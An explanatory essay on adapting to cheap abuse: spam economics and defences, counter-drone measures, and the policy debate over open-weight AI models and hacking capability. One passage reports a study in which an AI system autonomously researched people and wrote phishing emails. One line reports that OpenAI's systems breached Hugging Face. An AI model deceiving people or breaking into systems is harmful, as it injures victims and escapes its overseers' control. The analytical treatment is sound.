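The 28 orders, one for every 12.4 million messages, came to $2,731.88. Sending the messages by post would have cost at least $87 million. A spammer who hired someone else's botnet would have paid more than $25,000 for delivery, at the going rate of just under $80 per million messages, and earned about $1,400 in commission. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were running the campaign themselves, since each additional message cost them almost nothing.

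The researchers had diverted only about 1.5% of the botnet, and estimated that the whole campaign could bring in $3.5 million a year. They warned that this was speculative. With only 28 sales, chance alone could have moved the total by a third. Filtering by itself did not put spammers out of business because a spammer can send twice as many messages if a filter stops half of them.

Spammers leave everyone else to bear the cost of their messages. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, and the true ratio is probably higher because the estimate leaves out costs in other countries.

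### Blocklists, word filters and a federal law

From 1997, mail servers could check shared blocklists of computers known to send spam and refuse their messages. Spammers began sending through other people's computers, which eventually led them to build large botnets. Blocklists added individual machines quickly, but the owners of one botnet, Storm, had tens of thousands of others. In a study of Storm, 81% of the machines that reported back to their controllers appeared on one widely used blocklist at some point. Machines added during the study were typically listed within an hour and a half of receiving their instructions.

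Filters that examined a message's words could catch spam from a computer with no bad record. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised filters based on Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. The filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in genuine mail, then calculates:

The odds that a message is spam are the starting odds multiplied by a ratio for each word, which is the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in genuine mail.

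Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. "Pharmacy" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of genuine mail, a ratio of 50. The odds that a message containing it is spam are then 50 to 1, or 98%. "Meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of genuine mail, a ratio of 0.1. If the message contains both words, the odds fall to 5 to 1, or 83%, and a filter that blocks only messages above 90% would let it through. Filters of this kind treated words as independent, which they aren't, but they worked well in practice and could learn from each user's own mail.

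Spammers could exploit the same calculation by padding their messages with harmless words. They also misspelled suspicious words, put their text inside pictures, and wrote software that made each copy of a message slightly different.

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003. It required senders of commercial email to use honest subject lines, include a postal address, and stop emailing people who opted out. It did not require them to get permission first, and it overrode stricter state laws, including a California law that would have required permission. Established companies mostly complied, which is why their emails have an unsubscribe link. Spammers who were already hijacking computers had little reason to comply. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission advised against a national do-not-email list because spammers would use it to find working addresses.

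### Checking the sender

Email's original design let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Engineers added three checks:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail.
- DKIM adds a digital signature that the recipient's server can check against a public key published by the domain.
- DMARC lets the owner tell other servers what to do with a message if neither check confirms the domain in the "From" line, for example to reject it.

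These checks make it harder to impersonate a bank, but they can't show that a sender is honest. A spammer can register a new domain and authenticate mail from it, or break into a real person's account and send from there.

Many companies had no strong reason to set up the three authentication checks until the largest mail providers insisted. From February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo required all three from bulk senders, which Gmail defined as those sending its users about 5,000 or more messages a day. These senders also had to offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google later reported that its users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. Its figures count messages without authentication rather than spam, so some of the drop came from honest companies setting up the checks.

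### The shutdown of McColo

McColo, an American web host, housed the control centres of botnets that sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). On 11 November 2008, McColo's internet providers cut it off after seeing evidence of what it hosted. Google (2009) saw spam fall by 70%, then grow by 156% by January 2009, which would put it at about 77% of its earlier level. Spam had fully recovered by the second half of March.

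The computers were still infected, so the spammers only needed new places to control them from. They probably also learned not to rely on a single host. eWeek reported that Google thought they were adopting strategies to survive another such shutdown. Four months of less spam was still a good result for a few phone calls, but the shutdown of two chemical suppliers had disrupted the methamphetamine market for longer.

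### Three banks

In October 2010 a botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. It linked to a web address registered in Russia and a shop running on a computer in Brazil. The buyer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced this order in *Click Trajectories* while looking for the step spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion spam links over three months and made more than 100 purchases of drugs, fake luxury goods and software.

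Three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in more than 95% of the spam studied. A spammer could buy a new web address for about a dollar and had thousands of hosts to choose from. But few banks would knowingly accept such risky customers, and the researchers found nobody who could provide a new account in less than five days. When the researchers kept buying from the shops for another four months, they found that many had changed banks, but only one of the banks had not already appeared in the study.

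Higher banking costs matter because the business was less profitable than its sales suggest. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, estimated in slides that profit was about 16% of revenue. An increase in banking fees equal to 10% of revenue would eliminate more than half of that profit.

Card companies and brand owners soon tested the idea. In 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and increased its fines for banks that broke its rules. Brand owners bought fake goods to identify the seller's bank, then complained to the card company, which could make the bank close the account. A seller could lose weeks finding a new bank, and the old one might keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it had withheld to cover refunds. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) found that a focused campaign had devastated card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful action against pharmacies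 closed some and reduced orders at others, but many survived.

According to McCoy (2016), the sellers' payment processors responded by trying to detect and refuse test purchases, sometimes by sharing blacklists of suspected investigators. Enforcement therefore had to continue. But sellers could not easily switch to payments outside the banking system, because customers did not follow them. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked records of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After the service lost access to PayPal, customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Someone buying cheap pills can give up the purchase more easily than a ransomware victim trying to save a business, and so has less reason to learn to use Bitcoin.

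Making card companies into enforcers has a political drawback. Bridy (2015) points out in *Internet Payment Blockades* that brand and copyright owners had failed to get Congress or the courts to impose this duty on card companies. White House officials then helped arrange a voluntary agreement. A shop that loses its account this way may go bankrupt before a judge considers whether it broke the law.

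### Tests for humans

Websites also had to deal with *bots*, programs that open accounts, post advertisements or buy up tickets automatically. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista began asking people who submitted web pages to type the letters shown in a distorted picture, and reported that automated submissions fell by 95%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon later named such tests CAPTCHAs.

Bot owners could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Marti Motoyama and colleagues (2010) found services that charged about $1 per thousand solutions. At that price, a CAPTCHA added a tenth of a cent to the cost of a fake account, which was enough to discourage only the least profitable abuse.

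Then machines became better than people at solving CAPTCHAs. In 2014 Google researchers reported a program that read the company's hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Andrew Searles and colleagues (2023) tested 1,400 people, who took 9 to 15 seconds over distorted text and got between 50% and 84% of it right. Making the text harder would have shut out more people than bots. Picture puzzles, such as finding all the traffic lights, remained effective for longer, but by 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich could solve all of Google's in their tests.

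Websites increasingly judge visitors by their behaviour and browser instead of showing them a puzzle. Since 2018 a Google tool has given each visitor a score, and the site decides what to do about low scores. This saves most people time, but it requires more monitoring of visitors, and people who hide their identity for good reasons can look like bots. Some sites make each visitor's computer do a small calculation, which is trivial for one reader but takes a lot of computing power for someone requesting millions of pages.

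Other sites ask for a phone number or an identity document. Phone checks are often cheap to defeat. Cambridge researchers reported in 2025 that getting a fake account past one cost about 26 cents in the United States and almost $5 in Japan. Identity documents are harder to fake in bulk, but requiring them ends anonymous use and creates a store of documents that could be stolen.

### Phishing, crawlers and bug reports

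Writing was a large part of the cost of phishing emails tailored to one person, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. It was always a small part of the cost of mass spam, because one text could be sent to millions of people. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers into groups and sent each group a different kind of email. For one group, an AI system researched the members online and wrote the emails without human help, and about 54% of them clicked the link. Emails by human experts had the same click rate, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. The study was small and the volunteers had agreed to receive emails, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. The more important result is that attackers can now match the results of human experts without paying them.

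Phishing messages written by language models lack the spelling mistakes that used to give them away. Filters can still check the sender's record and the link's destination, and defenders have better models too. In 2023 Google said that a model for reading disguised text had improved Gmail's spam detection by 38%. Blocking payments through merchants' banks does little against password theft, because a stolen password doesn't pass through those banks. A login key that works only on the real website is a better defence, because users can't be tricked into typing it into a fake one.

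AI companies also run *crawlers*, bots that copy web pages to train models or answer questions. A website can publish a file to ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of these bots. Bots accounted for 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive requests, because they read obscure pages that Wikimedia does not keep ready for quick delivery. Unlike spam, crawlers help produce models that many people benefit from, but the websites still pay for the traffic.

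The curl project, which maintains a free program for transferring data, faced a similar imbalance with the bug bounty it began in April 2019. AI models later let anyone produce a convincing report of a flaw in minutes, while a volunteer might need hours to confirm that the flaw did not exist. Senders with no expertise had a small chance of a reward and risked almost nothing. Daniel Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty program* (2026), wrote that the "never-ending slop submissions take a serious mental toll".

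Stenberg, curl's creator, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them to another website, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Ending the reward removed the reason for sending worthless reports, much as losing a bank account removed the reason for sending spam, but it also removed a reason for skilled people to look for real flaws. AI can also help find real flaws, and *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

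### Lost mail and large providers

Spam still made up 47% of all email in 2024, according to the security company Kaspersky, but most people see little of it. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. In 2015, it said that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. At that rate, the filter could misfile up to 500,000 of every billion genuine messages, including some job offers and hospital appointments, and the sender and recipient may never find out.

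Small senders have the most trouble getting their email delivered. A large company can hire specialists to set up authentication and watch its complaint rate. A club that runs its own mail server may send too little mail to build a good reputation, or may share a block of internet addresses with a spammer. In 2022 Carlos Fenollosa, a Spanish engineer, gave up running his own mail server after 23 years because the big providers kept rejecting or hiding his messages. People in his position usually pay one of those providers to send their mail.

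Moving to a large provider gives people better filters, but it also gives a few companies great influence over what people read. During the 2020 American election, researchers at North Carolina State University signed up test accounts to candidates' mailing lists. Gmail marked more of the Republican campaigns' messages as spam, while Outlook and Yahoo marked more of the Democratic ones. The researchers had no reason to think the companies had done this deliberately. But the campaigns could not inspect the filters, and they could hardly stop writing to Gmail users.

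## Cheap drones as weapons and nuisances, 2014 to 2026

A small drone is a flying camera that most people can learn to use in an afternoon. Such drones became cheap because smartphone makers bought motion sensors, satellite navigation receivers and tiny cameras in such numbers that the price of each fell to a few dollars. A drone uses the motion sensors to measure its tilt many times a second and adjust its rotors, so the pilot only has to steer. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling a ready-to-fly model, the Phantom, for $679. Photographers, farmers, surveyors and rescue teams soon found uses for drones like it.

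Careless pilots, criminals and armed groups all cause harm with drones, and a measure that works against one may not work against the others. In January 2025 a man flew a drone weighing less than 250 grams more than a mile to look at a wildfire in Los Angeles, lost sight of it and hit a firefighting plane. The collision damaged the wing and temporarily grounded the plane, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). The man meant no harm, and a clear warning or a software limit might have stopped him.

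Prisons in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, 43% more than the year before. Charlie Taylor, the chief inspector of prisons, warned that the authorities had in effect given up the airspace above two high-security prisons. Smugglers who fly drones into prisons usually want them back and want to avoid arrest, so police who can trace pilots may deter them. Nets and secure windows help even if nobody finds the pilot. Tracing may not deter an armed group that doesn't mind losing its drone or being identified afterwards.

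### Islamic State around Mosul

In October 2016, two Kurdish soldiers became the first people killed by a drone belonging to Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria. The drone exploded while they were examining it. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) dates the peak of the group's drone campaign to the following spring, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, when the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month. On one day in early 2017, it flew about 70 drones and almost halted the Iraqi offensive. The head of American special operations said the only available response had been small arms fire.

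Islamic State's drones killed fairly few people, but they frightened soldiers and civilians who had not expected attacks from above. The group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, so closing one supplier would probably not have stopped the group. Reported sightings of its drones fell to only seven in September 2017. By then it had lost Mosul and most of Raqqa, its Syrian capital, so the decline may be due more to its defeat on the ground than to any defence against drones.

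### The closure of Gatwick

On the evening of 19 December 2018, people reported drones near the runway at Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport. New sightings kept the airport shut for 30 hours over three days, disrupting 1,000 flights and more than 140,000 passengers, according to FlightGlobal. The police eventually called in the army. The closure cost airlines an estimated £50 million (Detrick, 2019, *Gatwick’s December Drone Closure Cost Airlines $64.5 million*).

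Police also arrested a local couple and released them without charge two days later, according to DW's *British police release Gatwick drone suspects* (2018). The police later paid the couple £200,000 in compensation and legal costs, and no one has been convicted.

Police concluded that at least two drones had been flying. They collected 129 reported sightings, 109 from people they considered credible, such as pilots and airport staff. But nobody has published a confirmed photograph of the drones, and the chief constable admitted that some witnesses may have seen the police's own drones. An airport can't ignore such reports, because a collision could break a cockpit window or damage an engine. Somebody with a drone worth a few hundred pounds, or an honest but mistaken witness, can therefore cause millions of pounds in losses.

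### Nets, jammers and interceptors in Ukraine

Small drones were already causing serious damage in Ukraine before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. According to Hammes, separatists used them between 2015 and 2017 to destroy four depots holding hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition. After 2022, both armies came to depend on small drones. Ukraine said it made more than 2 million drones in 2024, many of them costing only a few hundred dollars each. By April 2025, UN human rights monitors had verified that short-range drones had killed 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635.

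Ukrainians have hung nets over roads and streets near the front, some of them old fishing nets sent by other European countries. Nets are cheap and work without anyone having to spot the drone first, but crews have to keep repairing them, and they don't stop shells. Both armies also jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots. Each side has repeatedly changed its drones to withstand the other's jammers, so a jammer that worked in spring may be much less useful by autumn. Jammers can also bring down the drones of the army using them.

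Russia also sends larger, long-range drones against Ukrainian cities. Ukraine listens for them with thousands of microphones that cost several hundred dollars each, and attacks them with machine guns, missiles and, increasingly, small interceptor drones.

An interceptor can cost far more than the drone it destroys. In 2017 David Perkins, an American general, described how an ally had used a Patriot missile worth about $3 million to shoot down a small drone that would have cost about $200 online. The defender had spent about 15,000 times as much as the attacker. That could make sense if the drone was about to destroy something worth more than $3 million, but no country could afford, or make, enough missiles to shoot down hundreds of drones a night this way.

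Ukraine's interceptors reportedly cost between $2,000 and $5,000 each. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research group, has estimated that one of Russia's long-range Shahed drones costs about $35,000. Even if it took three $5,000 interceptors to bring down one Shahed, the defender would spend less than half as much as the attacker. This comparison leaves out the cost of crews and detection equipment, but that cost is far easier to bear if each interceptor is cheap.

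Other countries can copy Ukraine's interceptors more easily than its other defences, because Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in 2022 and accepts jamming and falling debris that a country at peace would not. Attackers elsewhere can also learn from the war. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that the war has made it easier for violent groups to use drones in larger numbers, at higher speeds and over longer distances.

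### The airport closures of autumn 2025

On 9 September 2025, about 23 drones entered Poland and four Polish airports closed. Poland blamed Russia. Two weeks later, Copenhagen Airport suspended flights for four hours after reported drone sightings, and airlines cancelled at least 109 flights and diverted 51. Oslo's airport had a similar alarm that night, and Munich's suspended flights several times in early October. *Fact-checking Europe's 'drone problem'* (Paternoster and Schumann, 2025) counted ten disruptions in eight days in Belgium.

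Many of these reports remain unproven. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) report in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* that police closed their nine-month investigation in June 2026 and could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been at the airport. The Danish armed forces did conclude that drones had flown over military sites in the month of the shutdown. Norwegian police could not establish whether drones had been at Oslo either.

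*Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025) describes a review by the Dutch newspaper Trouw of about 60 drone reports from 11 countries between August and November 2025. Only four incidents, in Poland, Romania and Moldova, involved confirmed Russian drones. In 40 cases, no picture, radar record or debris showed that a drone had been there. Most of the others turned out to be hobby drones, ordinary aircraft, ships or stars.

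Russia may still have sent some of the unidentified drones. Belgium's defence minister said that flights near Kleine-Brogel, an air base believed to hold American nuclear weapons, looked like coordinated spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response*. A Belgian professor quoted by Paternoster and Schumann thought the drones too sophisticated, and the targets too well chosen, for amateurs. But a lack of proof isn't evidence that Russia was responsible, and a government that blames it too readily may help spread the alarm that Russia is thought to want.

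Airports' reactions seem to have changed more than the amount of illegal flying. Danish air traffic controllers reported 92 illegal drone flights near airports in 2024 and 107 in 2025 by November. Germany's count rose from 141 to 192. Over roughly the same period, disruptions quadrupled at the European airports that Paternoster and Schumann studied. In December 2024, a drone sighting interrupted flights at Copenhagen for only ten minutes. After the drones over Poland, airport managers had good reason to be more cautious, but that caution made each false alarm more expensive. Better detection could save a lot of money by letting airports establish quickly that no drone is there.

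### Registration, remote identification and built-in limits

The United States has required owners to register most drones since 2015. Owners must put a registration number on the drone, which makes them aware that there are rules but helps the police only if they recover the drone. *Remote identification* is more useful because the drone broadcasts its identity, its position and the pilot's location during the flight, so an officer with a receiver can find the pilot and talk to them. The United States and the EU have required it on most new drones since 2024.

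Remote identification works best against careless pilots, who have no reason to hide. Police also need to know how to use it, but in 2024 Congress's auditors found that many state and local forces knew little about it. Drones below 250 grams are often exempt. The drone that hit the firefighting plane may not have been broadcasting, and the FBI had to find its pilot by other means. In February 2026 the European Commission proposed extending registration and remote identification to all drones above 100 grams, according to DroneLife (2026). The change would cover many more careless pilots, along with many more people who have done nothing wrong.

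*Geofencing* keeps a drone out of restricted areas by comparing its position with a map of them (Fortune, 2015). DJI introduced it voluntarily in 2013 and was expanding it in 2015. In January 2024, the company began replacing the hard limits in Europe with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It did the same in the United States on 13 January 2025, days after the collision in Los Angeles, and began extending the change worldwide that November, according to DroneDJ (2025).

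DJI (2025) said it created the limits when drone rules were sparse, and that regulators now hold pilots responsible for their own flights. The change also helps people with permission to fly in restricted areas, such as engineers inspecting an airport building, who previously had to ask DJI to unlock their drones. DJI told critics that geofencing had always been meant to educate pilots rather than enforce the law.

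But a built-in limit protects the public from pilots who have never looked at an airspace map and who may also ignore a warning. Microsoft made Windows safer by turning on its firewall for people who would never have done it themselves, and DJI gave up a similar advantage. Geofencing covered only some manufacturers' drones and could fail. Lawyers for the pilot in Los Angeles said he had relied on it.

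Nobody can easily count the flights that geofencing prevented. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, says it receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports. It was using the same figure years before DJI's change, which suggests there has been no huge increase, but the figure is too rough to show a smaller one.

### Jamming, shooting and the law

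Ordinary airport radar often misses small drones, so airports are adding other sensors, including thermal cameras and microphones. Most of their equipment can only detect drones, not stop them, according to The Star's *Drone incursions* (2025). Stopping them is more dangerous. A jammer can also interfere with phones, emergency radios and aircraft equipment. The jammed drone may land safely, fly home or fall, which could injure somebody in a crowd.

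Bullets and missiles fired at drones can also hit people or property when they fall. Danish officials decided not to shoot at the drones reported over Copenhagen Airport because of the passengers, parked planes and nearby fuel depots, according to Daily Sabah's *Danish police probe drone incident that shut Copenhagen Airport* (2025). Police could not later establish that there had been any drones, so shooting would also have meant firing at something unidentified.

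American law long kept local police from disabling drones. Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026) explains that destroying a drone is a federal crime because the law treats it as an aircraft, and that intercepting its signals could violate the Wiretap Act. Another law forbids jamming. Congress had exempted only certain federal agencies, so a state prison that disabled a drone carrying drugs took a legal risk.

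The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, allows trained state and local police and prison staff to act against drones that pose a credible threat. Federal rules followed on 1 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes two levels of certification. Officers certified at the lower level can detect, track and confiscate drones and warn their pilots. To jam, take over or destroy a drone, they need a separate certificate from an FBI training centre. They may use only approved equipment and may keep the data they collect only for a limited time.

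On 2 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the use of radio, gave these agencies permission to transmit for 180 days, or until about 29 December. Its *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* says the FCC does not consider certified officers liable under the ban on jamming. CTIA, which represents the mobile phone industry, has asked the commission to reconsider. It argues that Congress never exempted local police from the ban and that the FCC can't do so on its own. It also wants a closely monitored trial before police start jamming across the country. A trial is sensible, because nobody yet knows how much routine police jamming would disrupt phones in a crowded city.

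### The World Cup and the limits on foreign drones

The 2026 World Cup was the first large test of the new American arrangements. On match days the FAA banned unauthorised flights within three nautical miles of each stadium, and violators risked fines of up to $100,000, according to Reuters' *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites*. By 15 July the FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones around the 11 American venues. It seized more than 700 during the tournament and reported no major security incidents, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026).

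Partway through the tournament, an official said the authorities had stopped more than 300 drones without force, according to Mehr News Agency's *Over 1,000 drones discovered since FIFA World Cup 2026 start* (2026), which puts federal spending on the effort at several hundred million dollars. The results are encouraging for the control of careless flying, since teams often found the pilot as well as the drone. They are much weaker evidence about defence against armed attack, because no armed drone is known to have reached a World Cup stadium, though the FBI said in June that it had foiled a plot to use explosive drones near a martial arts event at the White House. Thousands of FBI agents also supported the tournament. Local police will have $500 million in federal grants over two years, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense*, but they have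 yet to show that they can protect an ordinary football match or a county jail without the FBI's help.

The United States has also restricted the drones themselves. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* reports that in December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their main components to a list of equipment it will not authorise for sale. The FCC said then that people could keep using drones they already owned. The government's main concern was that Chinese companies might pass on sensitive data. The restriction may reduce that risk over time, but American-made drones can also hit planes or carry drugs into prisons.

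### Europe's drone defences

European governments began spending heavily after the alarms of 2025. The Netherlands planned to spend up to €2.5 billion on air defences, including an anti-drone cannon and equipment to detect and jam drones. The EU wants a shared system for detecting, tracking and stopping drones to be fully in place by the end of 2027, and further defences on its eastern border by the end of 2028.

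A leaked European Defence Agency report suggests that only about a third of the EU's counter-drone programmes will deliver by 2030, according to Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026). Investment rose sixfold in 2025, so money is not the main obstacle. Fakti's *Europe lags behind in drone development* (2026) says the report attributes the delays to separate national purchasing, systems that don't work well together and too few places to test them.

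Drones also change faster than governments usually buy weapons, so some equipment could be obsolete before it arrives. In September 2026 the EU held the first meeting of an alliance of European and Ukrainian drone makers, which is meant to speed up development. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, said Europe needed to design new drones in weeks rather than months, with defences that keep pace, according to The Brussels Times' *EU and Ukraine join forces to fast-track drone defence innovation* (2026). Airports can't work that fast, because they have to be sure a new jammer won't interfere with passenger planes.

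## The argument over adapting to AI, 2019 to 2026

Unlike a drone, which has to be built and shipped, an AI model can spread as a file. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. A company can monitor the users of a closed model that runs on its own computers, and can cut them off. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer do either, and users can remove the safeguards it trained in. People who worry about the misuse of AI disagree about how long anyone can keep a dangerous capability scarce and what to do in the meantime.

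### How fast capabilities spread

The most capable models are closed, but open ones follow within months. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. In July the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap on hacking tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

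UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show how either model would do against an alert security team. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

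The price of a given capability also falls quickly. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28, about 98% less, for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model released five months later. Another pair of models differed much less, at $15.17 and $6.12. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

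A sudden advance can widen the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open models stay six or seven months behind the older trend, they will match Mythos Preview in May or June 2027, 13 or 14 months after its announcement. They could get there sooner. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI at finding known flaws, though not at turning flaws into attacks.

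### The case for keeping dangerous capabilities scarce

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most general argument against relying on adaptation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home from ordinary materials. A few people among billions would have used them, and cities could not have adapted.

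Bostrom's hypothesis applies as long as some people want to cause destruction and governments can't reliably stop them or coordinate with each other. Escaping the danger might therefore take very intrusive policing and some form of global government, and he recognised that both could become dangerous. He left open whether the hypothesis was true, but thought nobody should be confident that it was false.

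Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a more specific proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want to indefinitely deny terrorists access to AI that could help them build a biological weapon or disable a power grid. Governments and companies would track advanced chips to stop terrorists from training or running their own models, guard model weights against theft, and build safeguards into models to prevent misuse of those that companies offer to the public.

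Their argument depends on how much harm a single failure can do. A bank can tolerate a defence that stops 99 frauds out of 100, but stopping 99 attackers out of 100 isn't good enough if one engineered virus could kill millions of people.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI has so far affected jobs slowly, as earlier technologies did, but considers its dangers abnormal. According to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree with him, he reasons that AI models acquire abilities their developers did not expect, so they could quickly become dangerous in many new fields, and experience with older technologies is a poor guide. Thompson thinks this could justify "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products". Such a power would let officials act against dangers nobody had foreseen when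 the law was written. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he doesn't say exactly which restrictions he wants.

The American government has already used a power of this kind. According to a notice linked from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Adaptation buffers and resilience

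Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, agrees that the danger is real but thinks dangerous capabilities can't be kept scarce for long. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes rules for the most advanced models from rules for a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so governments can monitor those companies. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so rules against it have to cover more and more people.

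She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually officials would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Chip controls might stop a company from building a huge computing cluster, but they can't stop somebody from running an older model on eight graphics cards in a basement.

Toner would instead use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can help power companies improve their security, build the newest models into defensive software, screen DNA orders, stockpile masks and plan how to recover. Her examples include avoidance, defence and remedy, though she says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and that experts would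 need to choose the actual measures. Delaying the release of open equivalents would make the buffer longer, as would better forecasts, because people could start preparing earlier.

Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on how short any delay is likely to be. If restrictions gain only a few months, they argue, the urgent task is to build *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They cite computer worms, which people dealt with by repairing software, and the American government's failed attempt to restrict encryption. They want governments to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies test their defences, and to pay people who find flaws, not only those in technology companies' products.

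They also expect restrictions to grow. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to license new models and ban some open ones, and might also control what researchers can publish. It would face the same demands with the next powerful digital technology. Nuclear controls were expensive too, but they relied on enriched uranium being hard to get, and governments did not have to rebuild them every few years.

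Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs money and cooperation from many public bodies, and that the American government is bad at organising this. This is a serious problem for their case, because a government too disorganised to pay for hospital security may still be able to order one company to stop selling one model.

### Short delays and tests of failure

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access may help in the short run. Toner values the existing delay before open models catch up. People who call for nonproliferation often tell her, when pressed, that they want to delay open releases by a year or two, although Hendrycks and his co-authors want an indefinite delay. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the independent developer Willison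 (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

It is still unsettled how long the release of a model's weights should be delayed and who can impose the delay. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is about as long as it took, on average, to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

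Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it. An opponent of releasing dangerous models replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both points are right, but most hospitals don't have AI engineers as Hugging Face does.

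Hendrycks and his co-authors would count one catastrophic attack as a failure, even after years of success. Toner says her own strategy could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years, if power and water companies took too long to improve their security, or if somebody made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a cheaper way to train models could suddenly defeat restrictions, and that the damage would be worse if nobody had invested in resilience. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, but don't say how much harm would persuade them that resilience had failed.

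### Project Glasswing

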